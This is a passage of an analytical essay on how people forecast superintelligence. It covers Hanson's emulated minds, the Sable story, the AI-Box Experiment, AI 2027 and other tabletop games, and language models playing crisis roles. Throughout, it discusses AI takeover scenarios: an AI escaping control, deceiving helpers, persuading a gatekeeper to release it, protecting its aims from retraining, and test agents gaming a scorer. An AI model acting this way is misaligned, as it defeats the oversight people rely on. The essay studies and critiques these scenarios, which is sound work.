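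Critics also complain, more generally, that nobody can test the theory, because they say it makes predictions about a future superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it. Yudkowsky and Soares's use of Vingean uncertainty makes this problem worse, because someone who declines to predict the path gives others few chances to catch a mistake before the end. Another reader replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so it is unreasonable to ask for examples now. That may be true of the behaviour, but researchers can use present systems to study the theory's premises about how training shapes an AI's aims. In his Lawfare review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considered parts of the case still open, as the title indicates.

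A chess program can be a safe bet without being unbeatable in every position, but it needs a reasonable start. In November 2020 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after giving up two pawns, but no program could win with only a king. A new superintelligence would start out with people controlling the electricity and most of the world's machinery, and we can't learn from the comparison with chess how much of a handicap that would be.

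There are also things that no amount of intelligence can predict. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that a small error in our knowledge of a ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball bounces off a disk with a radius of 2 centimetres. An error the size of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 collisions, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. To predict one more collision, we would have to measure the starting position five times as precisely. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can usefully be, because beyond some point in the future, more computation doesn't improve a forecast.

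This is a sound objection to the idea that a superintelligence could plan decades ahead in perfect detail. But a good pinball player keeps the ball in play without predicting its whole path, by watching it and using the flippers. An AI that could observe and correct often enough might reach its aim in the same way, so chaos would stop it mainly when it had to act once and could not adjust afterwards.

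The comparison with chess also assumes two players and a clear result. In reality, there may be many AI systems with different aims, and some may side with people. It is also unclear what winning would mean. An AI might end up with far more resources than humanity and have no reason to harm anyone, or it might kill everyone. Both could count as victories, but only the second is what Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

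Finally, a chess player can't change the opponent's program during the game, whereas AI developers change their AIs all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think these changes will stop helping once an AI is strong enough to resist them, so people must get its aims right before then, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. People could then observe problems and correct them, as they did with successive language models. If so, the aims of the eventual superintelligence would depend on what happened along the way, and nobody could predict them without knowing a good deal about those events.

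## Robin Hanson's scenario of emulated human minds

Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that superhuman minds needn't be unknowable, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world run by brain emulations, or ems. An em starts with the memories and habits of the person it came from, so Hanson could use what social scientists know about people to work out how ems would live. A fast em has weak superhumanity in Vinge's sense, but its aims and ways of thinking are still human.

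Few if any other books describe a world after human-level machines in as much detail as Hanson's. He covers the pipes that would cool em cities, the hours ems would work and the occasions when they would swear.

### Assume cheap ems and change little else

Hanson assumes that people can make emulated minds ("ems") cheaply, copy them and run them at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. He leaves the rest of the world as it is unless he has a reason to change it. He works out what standard results from physics, economics and other sciences imply for a world with ems, and uses each answer to address the next question. Where he needs a number, he picks the most likely value, or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

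In George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a research proposal from 2015, Hanson called this work "mostly opportunistic and qualitative". He had found formal models slow and narrow, and thought he was less likely to miss something important if he covered many topics quickly. He had mostly skipped the transition to the em world because he thought he could say more about the world that followed. He argued that a partly working emulation is worth very little, so the transition would probably be abrupt and hard to forecast.

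Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's estimate of his own accuracy. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without assuming that they hold. Taken at face value, these figures imply that he gave the assumptions a probability of about one in three, or less if the book would also be useful in a world without ems. He was therefore not predicting that the age of em would happen. It is also unclear how anyone would check whether a book had "usefully informed" a situation.

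### From copying to wages

Hanson's best-known result is that ems would earn very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an em costs $2 an hour to run, and that a company has one em programmer whose work is worth $50 an hour. The company can copy her along with her skills, and it gains from each copy whose work is worth more than $2 an hour. Companies fill the most valuable jobs first, so each further copy is worth a little less. They keep adding copies until the last one's work is worth only about $2 an hour. No employer then has to pay any copy much more than that, because an identical worker is available for about $2.

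The programmer might refuse to let anyone copy her for less than $20 an hour. This would work if she were the only good programmer with an emulation. But employers can use copies of someone else, so the result depends on how many different people have ems in the market. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A worldwide limit on copying could prevent this, but he thinks it would require surveillance that would be hard to manage.

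Hanson calls these wages Malthusian, and points out that most humans before the industrial era lived at about this level. The ems wouldn't go hungry or fall ill, and they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Ordinary humans could no longer compete with ems for wages, but as a group they would start out owning the em economy and quickly become rich.

Hanson then infers from low wages how ems would work. When labour costs little more than hardware, employers want to avoid paying for the hours a worker rests. They can copy a rested em at the start of the day and end or retire the copy when its task is done. Hanson calls such a copy a spur and expects spurs to do most of the work, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Spurs do not build up experience from their tasks, so they suit jobs where little carries over from one day to the next. The ems who accept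 this arrangement would be those who think of ending a spur as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying.

### Speed, growth and the end of the era

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, two ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A light signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to the ems, about the time of a fast human reaction. Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few very dense cities.

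Hanson also expects the em economy to double every month or so, whereas today's economy takes about fifteen years. Doubling monthly would make the em economy about 4,000 times larger within a year. He supports this doubling time with two arguments. First, factories and machine shops now take one to three months to make as much machinery as they contain, and in an em economy they could make workers just as quickly. Second, growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and a third jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

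The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, called this the book's "single craziest claim" on the blog Econlib. He expected shortages of land and raw materials, along with ordinary rules such as zoning, to slow the economy, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps. He added that any city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

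Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and the factory argument assumes that mines and power stations can expand as fast as factories. But a doubling time of a year would still be one-fifteenth of today's, so Hanson's case for much faster growth doesn't depend on his estimate of a month.

Hanson estimates, by comparing past eras, that the age of em would last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. He expects something else to follow, perhaps once ems have built human-level AI that doesn't copy brains, but says he can tell us little about it.

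If ems run as fast as Hanson expects, even this short period is less safe for humans than it sounds. Hanson hopes that ems would leave humans their property, much as we leave retired people theirs. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing that property, the chance in a single calendar year would be about 40 percent, which assumes about 100 em generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be about 18 percent, which is still alarming. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope".

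### What depends on ems being human

The argument about wages would work for any worker that companies can copy cheaply, including one with no human feelings. Other results depend heavily on human psychology. For example, Hanson cites research showing that mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, while rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute. He infers that workers need to rest for roughly a tenth of the day and should take a break every hour or two. Many em tasks would therefore last about an hour. This conclusion would fail if someone found a way to remove fatigue from em minds.

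Much of *The Age of Em* depends on the inference that ems will behave as people do in the same situation, because ems are copies of people. This inference can be wrong if employers copy unusual people, if the copies change, or if the original finding about people was false.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias was willing to apply economics to ems, and even to extraterrestrials, but didn't expect extraterrestrials to form couples. The person who replied, evidently Hanson, defended only the economics, saying it was mostly robust enough to describe people who take amphetamines or have been castrated. That seems right, but the book also has chapters on love, ritual and friendship.

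### Who would be copied?

Hanson says that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. In a second post on Econlib (2016), he argued that the entire analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory predicts who that would be. He thought at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners copied the most docile people and kept them as slaves. In a summary on Econlib, he added that on this view ems would hardly differ from other kinds of AI, and discussing their love lives would be silly.

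Copying would also help a cruel employer. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that an owner could make a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives and see how much they achieved. The owner could then threaten all the other copies with pain if they achieved less. Employers today can't know a worker's abilities so precisely, and Caplan thought this was their only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves.

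Hanson replied that pain seems to be useful only for the most routine physical work. Employers who want people to think carefully or take the initiative mostly motivate them in other ways, and he thought the few hundred most productive people alive would be the best guide to ems. Owning an em would also bring little profit if it could earn barely more than its running costs. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

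Caplan's best counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson had read much more of the research on productivity, but nearly all of it is about workers who can't be copied, most of whom can quit. We can't use it to determine how productive an obedient em would be after its owner had tested dozens of copies.

Hanson doubted that docility mattered to most of the book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He went through them passage by passage in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". Hanson did his own count in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of the 23 passages, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or only disputed a word. Of the other 19, he found that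 Caplan disagreed with 12. Half of those 12 objections assumed ems are like robots.

| How to count | Share Caplan rejects |
|---|---|
| Caplan's own impression | 80% |
| Hanson's count | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Counting the six "robot-like" objections as agreements, as Hanson did | 31% (6 of 19) |
| Leaving those six passages out | 46% (6 of 13) |
| Leaving out three passages that Caplan accepted but called "very vague" | 75% (12 of 16) |

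These figures record only one critic's opinions, so they don't measure accuracy, but they give a rough idea of how much depends on who gets copied. Besides the six objections in the table, two more relied on Caplan's view that ems would be slaves and own nothing. His premise about docile slaves therefore accounts for eight of the 19 passages, or 42 percent, which is a lot for one assumption but much less than 90 percent.

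### How long would the minds stay human?

Even if employers copied a good range of people, competition might still change the copies. Hanson allows for limited adjustments to em minds, and suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desires because they don't need sex to reproduce. But he assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) describes the assumptions about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand as the book's most uncertain.

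Alexander thought that small adjustments would be enough to make ems "effectively inhuman". Employers could apply something like a stimulant to chosen parts of the brain, and if it damaged an em, they could reload an earlier copy. They could run trials on thousands of identical subjects. They might control an em's reward centre so that it wanted to think only about its task.

A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, pointed out that the incentive to alter ems would be strong. If one altered em could do the same work with 10 percent less processing power, its copies might take over a whole industry. When wages are close to running costs, a saving of 10 percent is decisive. The competition behind Hanson's firmest result therefore also threatens the assumption that ems stay human-like, on which much of the book depends.

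Hanson thought Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. People who take breaks get more done, however motivated they are, and a wandering mind may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. Love and sex help people maintain relationships. He noted that Alexander wrote long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and doubted that drugs to keep him focused on his immediate task would make him more productive overall. When another of Caplan's readers suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this.

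These are good reasons to expect crude changes to do more harm than good, but they apply less well to spurs, the short-lived copies who would do most of the work. A copy that will end within the hour gains little from a mind that wanders towards new opportunities, and it has little need to maintain relationships. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era, but even in one calendar year, a researcher running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand subjective years to study how to alter minds.

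### Institutions and unreliable studies

Hanson often assumes that a more competitive world will adopt more efficient institutions. He suggests that ems might make decisions with prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. Alexander noted that Hanson had invented these markets and spent decades promoting them. He compared the assumption to a 1900 forecast by the engineer John Watkins that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Hanson had cited Watkins as a successful forecaster, but Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

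Hanson's reply to the review did not address this objection. He could have said that nobody goes out of business for using the letter X, whereas an em firm with a bad way of making decisions might soon lose its customers to copies of a better-run rival. But companies compete fiercely today and still rarely use prediction markets, so either competition is too weak to make firms adopt them or they are less useful than he thinks.

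The findings about people may also be false. Some commenters on Overcoming Bias pointed to the replication crisis, in which many published psychology results failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They also noted that research subjects are often unrepresentative of humanity. Hanson replied that he had tried to rely on the less sloppy work and had flagged his weaker guesses.

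One of these guesses, about how common lesbians would be among ems, was based on evidence that lesbians earn more than other women. A commenter thought they earn more mainly because fewer of them have children. If so, the finding could replicate perfectly and still not be evidence about ems, who would rarely raise children, so we need to know what causes a fact about people before we can judge whether it would hold for ems.

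### Emulation after the rise of other AI

Hanson expected ems to come first, perhaps within a century, and thought other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. He based this largely on informal conversations with AI experts, who told him that their own fields had covered about 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. When the writer Calum Chace called this view dogmatic, Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Chace on Age of Em* that it was no more dogmatic than expecting the opposite order.

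Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, but hadn't asked any neuroscientists about emulation. He also argued that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. For example, they built cars with combustion engines without first learning to make artificial muscles. So far he has been right that AI would come before emulation.

Emulation has progressed, but it is still very far from a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the nervous systems of a tiny worm and the adult fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or roughly 0.2 percent of the brain. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from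 about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, partly because AI now traces the neurons in the images. Bostrom had expected the help to go the other way, from emulation research to AI.

Hanson listed three technologies that ems require: fast enough computers, good enough scans and accurate models of brain cells. He said that any of them could come last. People would see the transition coming if computers came last, but ems might arrive without warning if cell models did. All three are still missing for a human brain, but work on the fruit fly suggests that cell models may come last. Researchers have the fly's wiring diagram and can simulate a nervous system of that size on a single graphics processor, yet nobody has a faithful emulation of a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers still can't work out what a neuron does from its structure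 alone, and don't know which biological details an emulation has to include.

The first ems would also be very expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips. The calculations are in appendices mostly written by an AI model, so they deserve some caution. But if 20,000 chips were enough and each rented for $2 an hour, an hour of an em's work would cost $40,000. Hanson's argument about wages would still hold, but ems would displace hardly anyone until that cost had fallen more than a thousandfold. The memo also notes that most demonstrations so far leave out the changes in the brain that allow it to learn, and an em that couldn't learn would be of little use to an employer.

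Hanson thought his method could also work for AI other than ems. In the 2015 proposal, he planned to spend three years applying it to AI that grows out of the steady accumulation of software tools. He would use evidence about the cost and productivity of software instead of evidence about people. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than the one to ems, because AI below human level is already worth money. Today's leading systems only partly fit that plan, since a single network trained on huge amounts of data now does jobs that used to need many separate tools.

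In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson still expected the world economy to go through a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster. That forecast is an extrapolation from past growth trends and doesn't require ems.

The argument about wages also applies to AI that doesn't copy brains, since a company can train a system once and run as many copies as it has hardware for. Nobody has to pay such a system a wage, so competition would instead push down the price its owner can charge. Hanson's figure assumed competition among copies of 1,000 different people, but if only a few companies sell the best systems, the price could stay well above the cost of the hardware.

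## Humans standing in for superintelligence

Hanson could draw on research about people because his ems would be copies of people. Most writers who put a superhuman mind in a scenario have no such research, so a person has to decide what the machine does, either as an author or as a player in a game.

Yudkowsky and Soares stood in for a superintelligence when they wrote the story of Sable, the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable is an AI that comes to want things its makers never intended. It escapes their control, gathers money and helpers, and eventually leaves no people alive. Readers can follow the story because much of what Sable does is what people already do, such as earning money, stealing and persuading others. They probably couldn't follow a real superintelligence's plan, even if someone could write it down.

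*AI 2027* has a series of AI characters, each more capable than the last. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo says the scenario took five people more than half a year of full-time work, and that over 100 people commented on a draft. This group came up with all the plans of the scenario's later AIs, which outthink everyone on Earth in the story.

### Games with an AI in them

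In 2002, Yudkowsky ran a two-player game he called the AI-Box Experiment. He played an AI confined to a computer, and the other player was a gatekeeper who had said that no AI could persuade them to release it. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. He has never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what changed the three gatekeepers' minds.

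Larger games usually follow the military tradition of the tabletop exercise. The best documented is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin got the idea for it in 2017 from a three-person role-play about the future of AI, "which did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Players had to pursue their role's goals realistically but not too cautiously, and as a rule of thumb, one action in ten was supposed to be something they thought only 10 percent likely. This is a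 sensible way to avoid stories in which the most likely thing happens at every step.

A later version of the game has eight fixed roles, with two leaders each from the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent" and rolls one die for every unit it puts into a project. Facilitators ran 43 more games between 2020 and 2024.

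In that version, AI is a tree of technologies that the players unlock, and nobody plays the AI, so the games are about what people do when they expect powerful AI. In almost every early game, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had turned out to be dangerous. Players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to do well, and cooperation was easier to establish when it began early. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported the project's results as support for the fear that runaway competition will make people adopt unsafe technology.

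The game is weaker evidence for a race than it sounds, because some of the race was built into its design. The designers made talent scarce partly to explore competition, and they assumed fast progress partly to make the game more dramatic. They also noticed that players with too many research options often chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough.

RAND has run hundreds of *"Day After" AGI Games*, simulated crises that prepare policymakers and industry leaders for the disruption that advanced AI might cause.

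The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while it was writing *AI 2027*. One of the roles in its games is the AI. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team wrote the scenario one period at a time and stopped to play when it reached the strangest parts of 2027. The team considered turning one of the games directly into the story, but decided to write its own and borrow ideas from the games.

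Kokotajlo's favourite discovery came from a game in which the players had their AIs design a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty worth signing. The president also used it to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on his team had been thinking about any of this beforehand.

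The players could base the treaty and the coup on familiar events, but they only guessed that a superhuman AI could build such a detector, and the rest of the story depends on that guess. A game like this is good for working out what people would do with a new technology, but it is a poor way to find out whether the technology is possible.

Some evidence suggests that role-play predicts human decisions. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong used nine real conflicts whose outcomes the participants didn't know. Students who only thought hard about the parties' positions picked the right decision 33 percent of the time and more experienced participants 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups who took the roles and argued with each other were right 60 percent of the time. In all nine conflicts, however, the participants were playing other humans. Avin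 and colleagues found that many of their players had some idea of what an American president wants but not of what the head of an AI laboratory wants, and no player has any experience of a superintelligence to draw on.

### The lower-bound argument

A human player can't show what a superintelligence would do but might be able to show the least it could do. The argument goes like this:

1. A human planner in this position could achieve X.
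2. The system has at least that planner's abilities and resources.
3. Therefore the system could achieve X, or something it likes better.

Using a human stand-in partly answers the editor who told Vinge that nobody could write his story about an amplified human, because the writer doesn't have to be as clever as the character. If a person can talk a gatekeeper into opening the box, a better talker can too, even if we have no idea what they would say. This argument is valid however much better the talker is, but its premises fail more easily than they seem to.

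The claim that a human planner could achieve X is less convincing when it rests on a story, because the story's author also controls the defenders. Suppose a burglar has to climb three floors, each with two staircases, one of which is guarded. If he guesses, he will get to the top one time in eight. A writer who places both the burglar and the guards can get him there every time without anything in the story looking wrong. The writer can do this unintentionally, because someone who knows where the plot is going will naturally think of guards who fit it.

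A tabletop exercise is better in this respect because other people play the defenders and want to win. But somebody still has to decide whether each move works. Avin and colleagues admit that in their early games these rulings depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world. They tried to correct for this by following the research and by asking players afterwards which rulings they disagreed with.

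It also matters whether the defenders have AI help. In *AI 2027*, an AI monitoring the company's network traffic notices the theft by China. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario developed with help from the AI Futures Project, sets several superhuman AIs against one another. The lower-bound argument, that an AI could do at least what a person could do in its place, then applies to every side, so it doesn't show which of them would win.

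A more awkward objection is that no human has taken over the world, though plenty have started with more than a server, a bank account and some gullible helpers. The usual answer is that an AI would have advantages no person has had, such as speed and the ability to copy itself. That may well be right, but the "human planner" is then someone who can think fifty times faster than everyone else and be in a thousand places at once. We have no record of how such people get on, so the first premise, that a human planner could take over the world, is now a conjecture about something like Hanson's ems rather than an observation about humans.

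### Does the system have what the planner has?

It is easy to grant that an imaginary mind better than us at everything has at least the planner's abilities, but harder to grant this for the systems that would come first. The early part of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these systems uneven abilities. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language, but does badly at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. The scenario compares it to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top experts at running experiments, but only as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running.

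A plan needs several abilities. If the system is worse than the planner at even one of them, the argument fails unless the system can find another way. Being far better at the others doesn't automatically make up for it. For example, a brilliant programmer who loses track of what he is doing after an hour can't carry out a plan that takes a month.

The system also lacks some things that human planners take for granted. It has no hands, so people or machines must do its physical work. It has no face, no legal identity and no old friends who would lend it money. Like a person, an AI could hire or deceive others, but a stranger's first large request tends to attract attention.

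A less obvious difference is that a human conspirator can wait ten years and still want the same thing, while an AI's goals may change during training. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain changes Agent-2's weights every day, so a six-month plan would span about 180 updates, any of which might alter the aim behind it. An AI could try to prevent this, but its plan would then have to include protecting its own aim, which a human planner never has to do.

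But the same Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and its owners can run thousands of copies at once. A thousand slightly inferior workers will usually beat one superior worker at searching for a weak spot. So we have to judge the second premise separately at each step of a story, by asking whether the AI is stronger or weaker at that step than the person who imagined it.

A book can set a higher lower bound than a game because its author has more time to think. Kokotajlo talks about AIs that think at 50 times human speed. When a group in Munich played the AI Futures Project's game, a month of the story passed every ten minutes. At that speed, the person playing the AIs had ten minutes to stand in for more than four years of thought. A success in the game is therefore impressive, but we can learn almost nothing from a failure. An author can spend a week on a decision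 that the character makes in a second.

### Ability without motive

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the system *could* achieve X, and it might not want to. In *AI 2027*, for example, the company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and survive on its own, but the tests can't show whether it would want to.

Suppose a scenario makes us 90 percent confident that a system could take control of a company. If the chance that it would try and succeed, given that it could, is 1 percent, the overall probability of a takeover is 0.9 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the overall probability is 45 percent. The scenario is the same in both cases, so the evidence for choosing between them has to come from elsewhere, such as the dispute over how training shapes an AI's aims.

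Games can easily hide this gap, because a player needs something to aim for. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers giving every faction its own winning conditions, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its goal. It also considers having no winning conditions and seeing what happens, which felt more "scientific" to the designer, who wasn't happy with either option. A player who takes over the world under the first set of rules is pursuing an assigned goal, while a player with no winning conditions has to make up a motive, and most of us would borrow one from a film.

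The argument also sets no upper limit on what the AI could do. After *AI 2027* appeared, a reader's comment suggested several strategies that had never come up in the games. One of the team agreed that they were plausible and said the players might have missed them through lack of imagination. So a human's failure to find a winning plan for the AI doesn't show that there isn't one.

It is equally mistaken to treat the missing limit as evidence of enormous ability, because many things we can't rule out never happen.

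### How much better could a planner be?

Kaj Sotala looked for evidence on this in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (first written in 2016), starting with human experts. On the account he follows, a firefighter or a chess master mostly doesn't compare options. Long practice with quick feedback has taught them to recognise what kind of situation they are in, and they know the right action once they recognise it. They run through a situation in their heads only when it is unfamiliar.

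People can mentally simulate only fairly simple scenarios. The psychologist Gary Klein estimated that a mental simulation usually has about three causes and six steps. Sotala describes an economist who used just three factors (inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate) to predict fairly accurately how Poland would move from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and didn't simulate anything. If working memory sets this limit, a machine without it could do much better.

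Tetlock's forecasting tournament is the best evidence that better-than-ordinary performance is possible. It used a score in which 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. In the second year the superforecasters improved to 0.07. Someone who gave the right answer the same probability every time would score 0.37 with a probability of 57 percent, 0.25 with about 65 percent and 0.07 with 81 percent. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

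Superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subject for most of the questions, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on their predictions. Sotala infers that large gains in foresight don't always require vastly more computation. The questions changed from year to year, so some of the improvement may be due to easier questions. Most questions were also about the next few months. Tetlock's earlier study found that experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, and a takeover plan involves many such forecasts.

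The Polish example shows another limit. The economist expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he thought the government would close unproductive factories, but it was less ruthless than it had promised. A simulation with ten thousand variables would have been wrong for the same reason if none of them represented the government's willingness to close the factories. The economist could add that variable once he had seen what happened, and an AI would also have to wait until then.

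Sotala also asks whether additional intelligence stops being useful at the top of the human range. He cites a long-term study of gifted American children in the top 1 percent. Of the lowest quarter of that group, 0.4 percent later got tenure at a leading university, compared with 3 percent of the highest quarter. Human brain size is limited partly by the birth canal and the energy the brain uses, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at exactly the same point.

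That argument seems persuasive, but it only gives us a reason to expect something better than the best humans, without telling us how much better. Sotala expects a superhuman planner to win by reacting better than its opponents to whatever comes up, rather than by foreseeing everything like a fictional mastermind. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put warfare in a class with poker, where good moves reliably improve the odds but the better player still loses some hands. A superhuman planner would do at least as well as a human one *on average*, though a story with a single ending makes the outcome look more certain than that.

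Sotala concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible, because he found no way to establish a minimum time. Not knowing the minimum should make us uncertain about the speed of a takeover rather than confident that it will be fast.

### Language models in the same chair

Researchers can now have an AI, rather than a person, play the role of an AI. If it behaves like the people who usually play that role, using humans as stand-ins for AI looks more reasonable.

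In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. They then had language models of the time simulate the same teams. The models chose broadly similar actions but could be more aggressive, and they differed from one another and, on particular decisions, from the experts. More tellingly, when the models had to write out a team's discussion, the imaginary players agreed with each other far too readily. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference, though real players' characters would presumably have affected their choices.

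Those models are long out of date. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used much stronger ones, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Much of their behavior would be familiar to a diplomatic historian. They announced plans they didn't intend to carry out, reasoned about what the other side believed, and judged how far they could trust its signals. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

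Other behaviour was much less familiar. A tactical nuclear weapon went off in about 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, however badly it was losing, and at most it reduced the level of violence. By contrast, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) found from records of American war games during the Cold War that senior officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play.

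The comparison is loose, because Payne had no human players and his crises weren't the ones in Pauly's archives. A model may also treat an exercise as a puzzle about winning in which nobody gets hurt. A person may do the same, but the officials in Pauly's archives had to return the next day to jobs that involved real weapons. Payne also found support for several classic theories of deterrence and escalation, but this is hard to interpret because the models were almost certainly trained on the work of the theorists, including Herman Kahn.

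### Are they human enough?

There is a decent argument that systems trained on human text will resemble people, because a model has to learn a good deal about how people think to predict what they will write next. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices from psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than the models that psychologists had built for the purpose.

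But Binz and colleagues were aiming at imitation, and AI companies mostly aren't. They take a model that has learned from text and train it to succeed at tasks, rewarding whatever works. The Go program AlphaGo was trained in a similar way, first on human games and then by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, it made a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen about one time in ten thousand. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. A person standing in for AlphaGo would have been very unlikely to play that move, even though AlphaGo had learned from human games.

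Motives may drift in the same way. Sable and the AIs in *AI 2027* have grander ambitions than a large group of AI agents that METR reported on in August 2026. Those agents had coordinated an attack during a test, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

It is also hard to use a model's behaviour as evidence that a scenario was right, because a model that acts like the AI in the scenario may simply have been trained on it. Sun asked Kokotajlo whether models trained on *AI 2027* might learn from it that taking over is what AIs do. He answered that a company whose safety depended on keeping such stories out of the training data would be in deep trouble anyway. He compared it to a rocket with raccoons living in the machinery, where you should take out the raccoons but still not get on the rocket. That is a good answer about safety, but it doesn't solve the problem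 of evidence.
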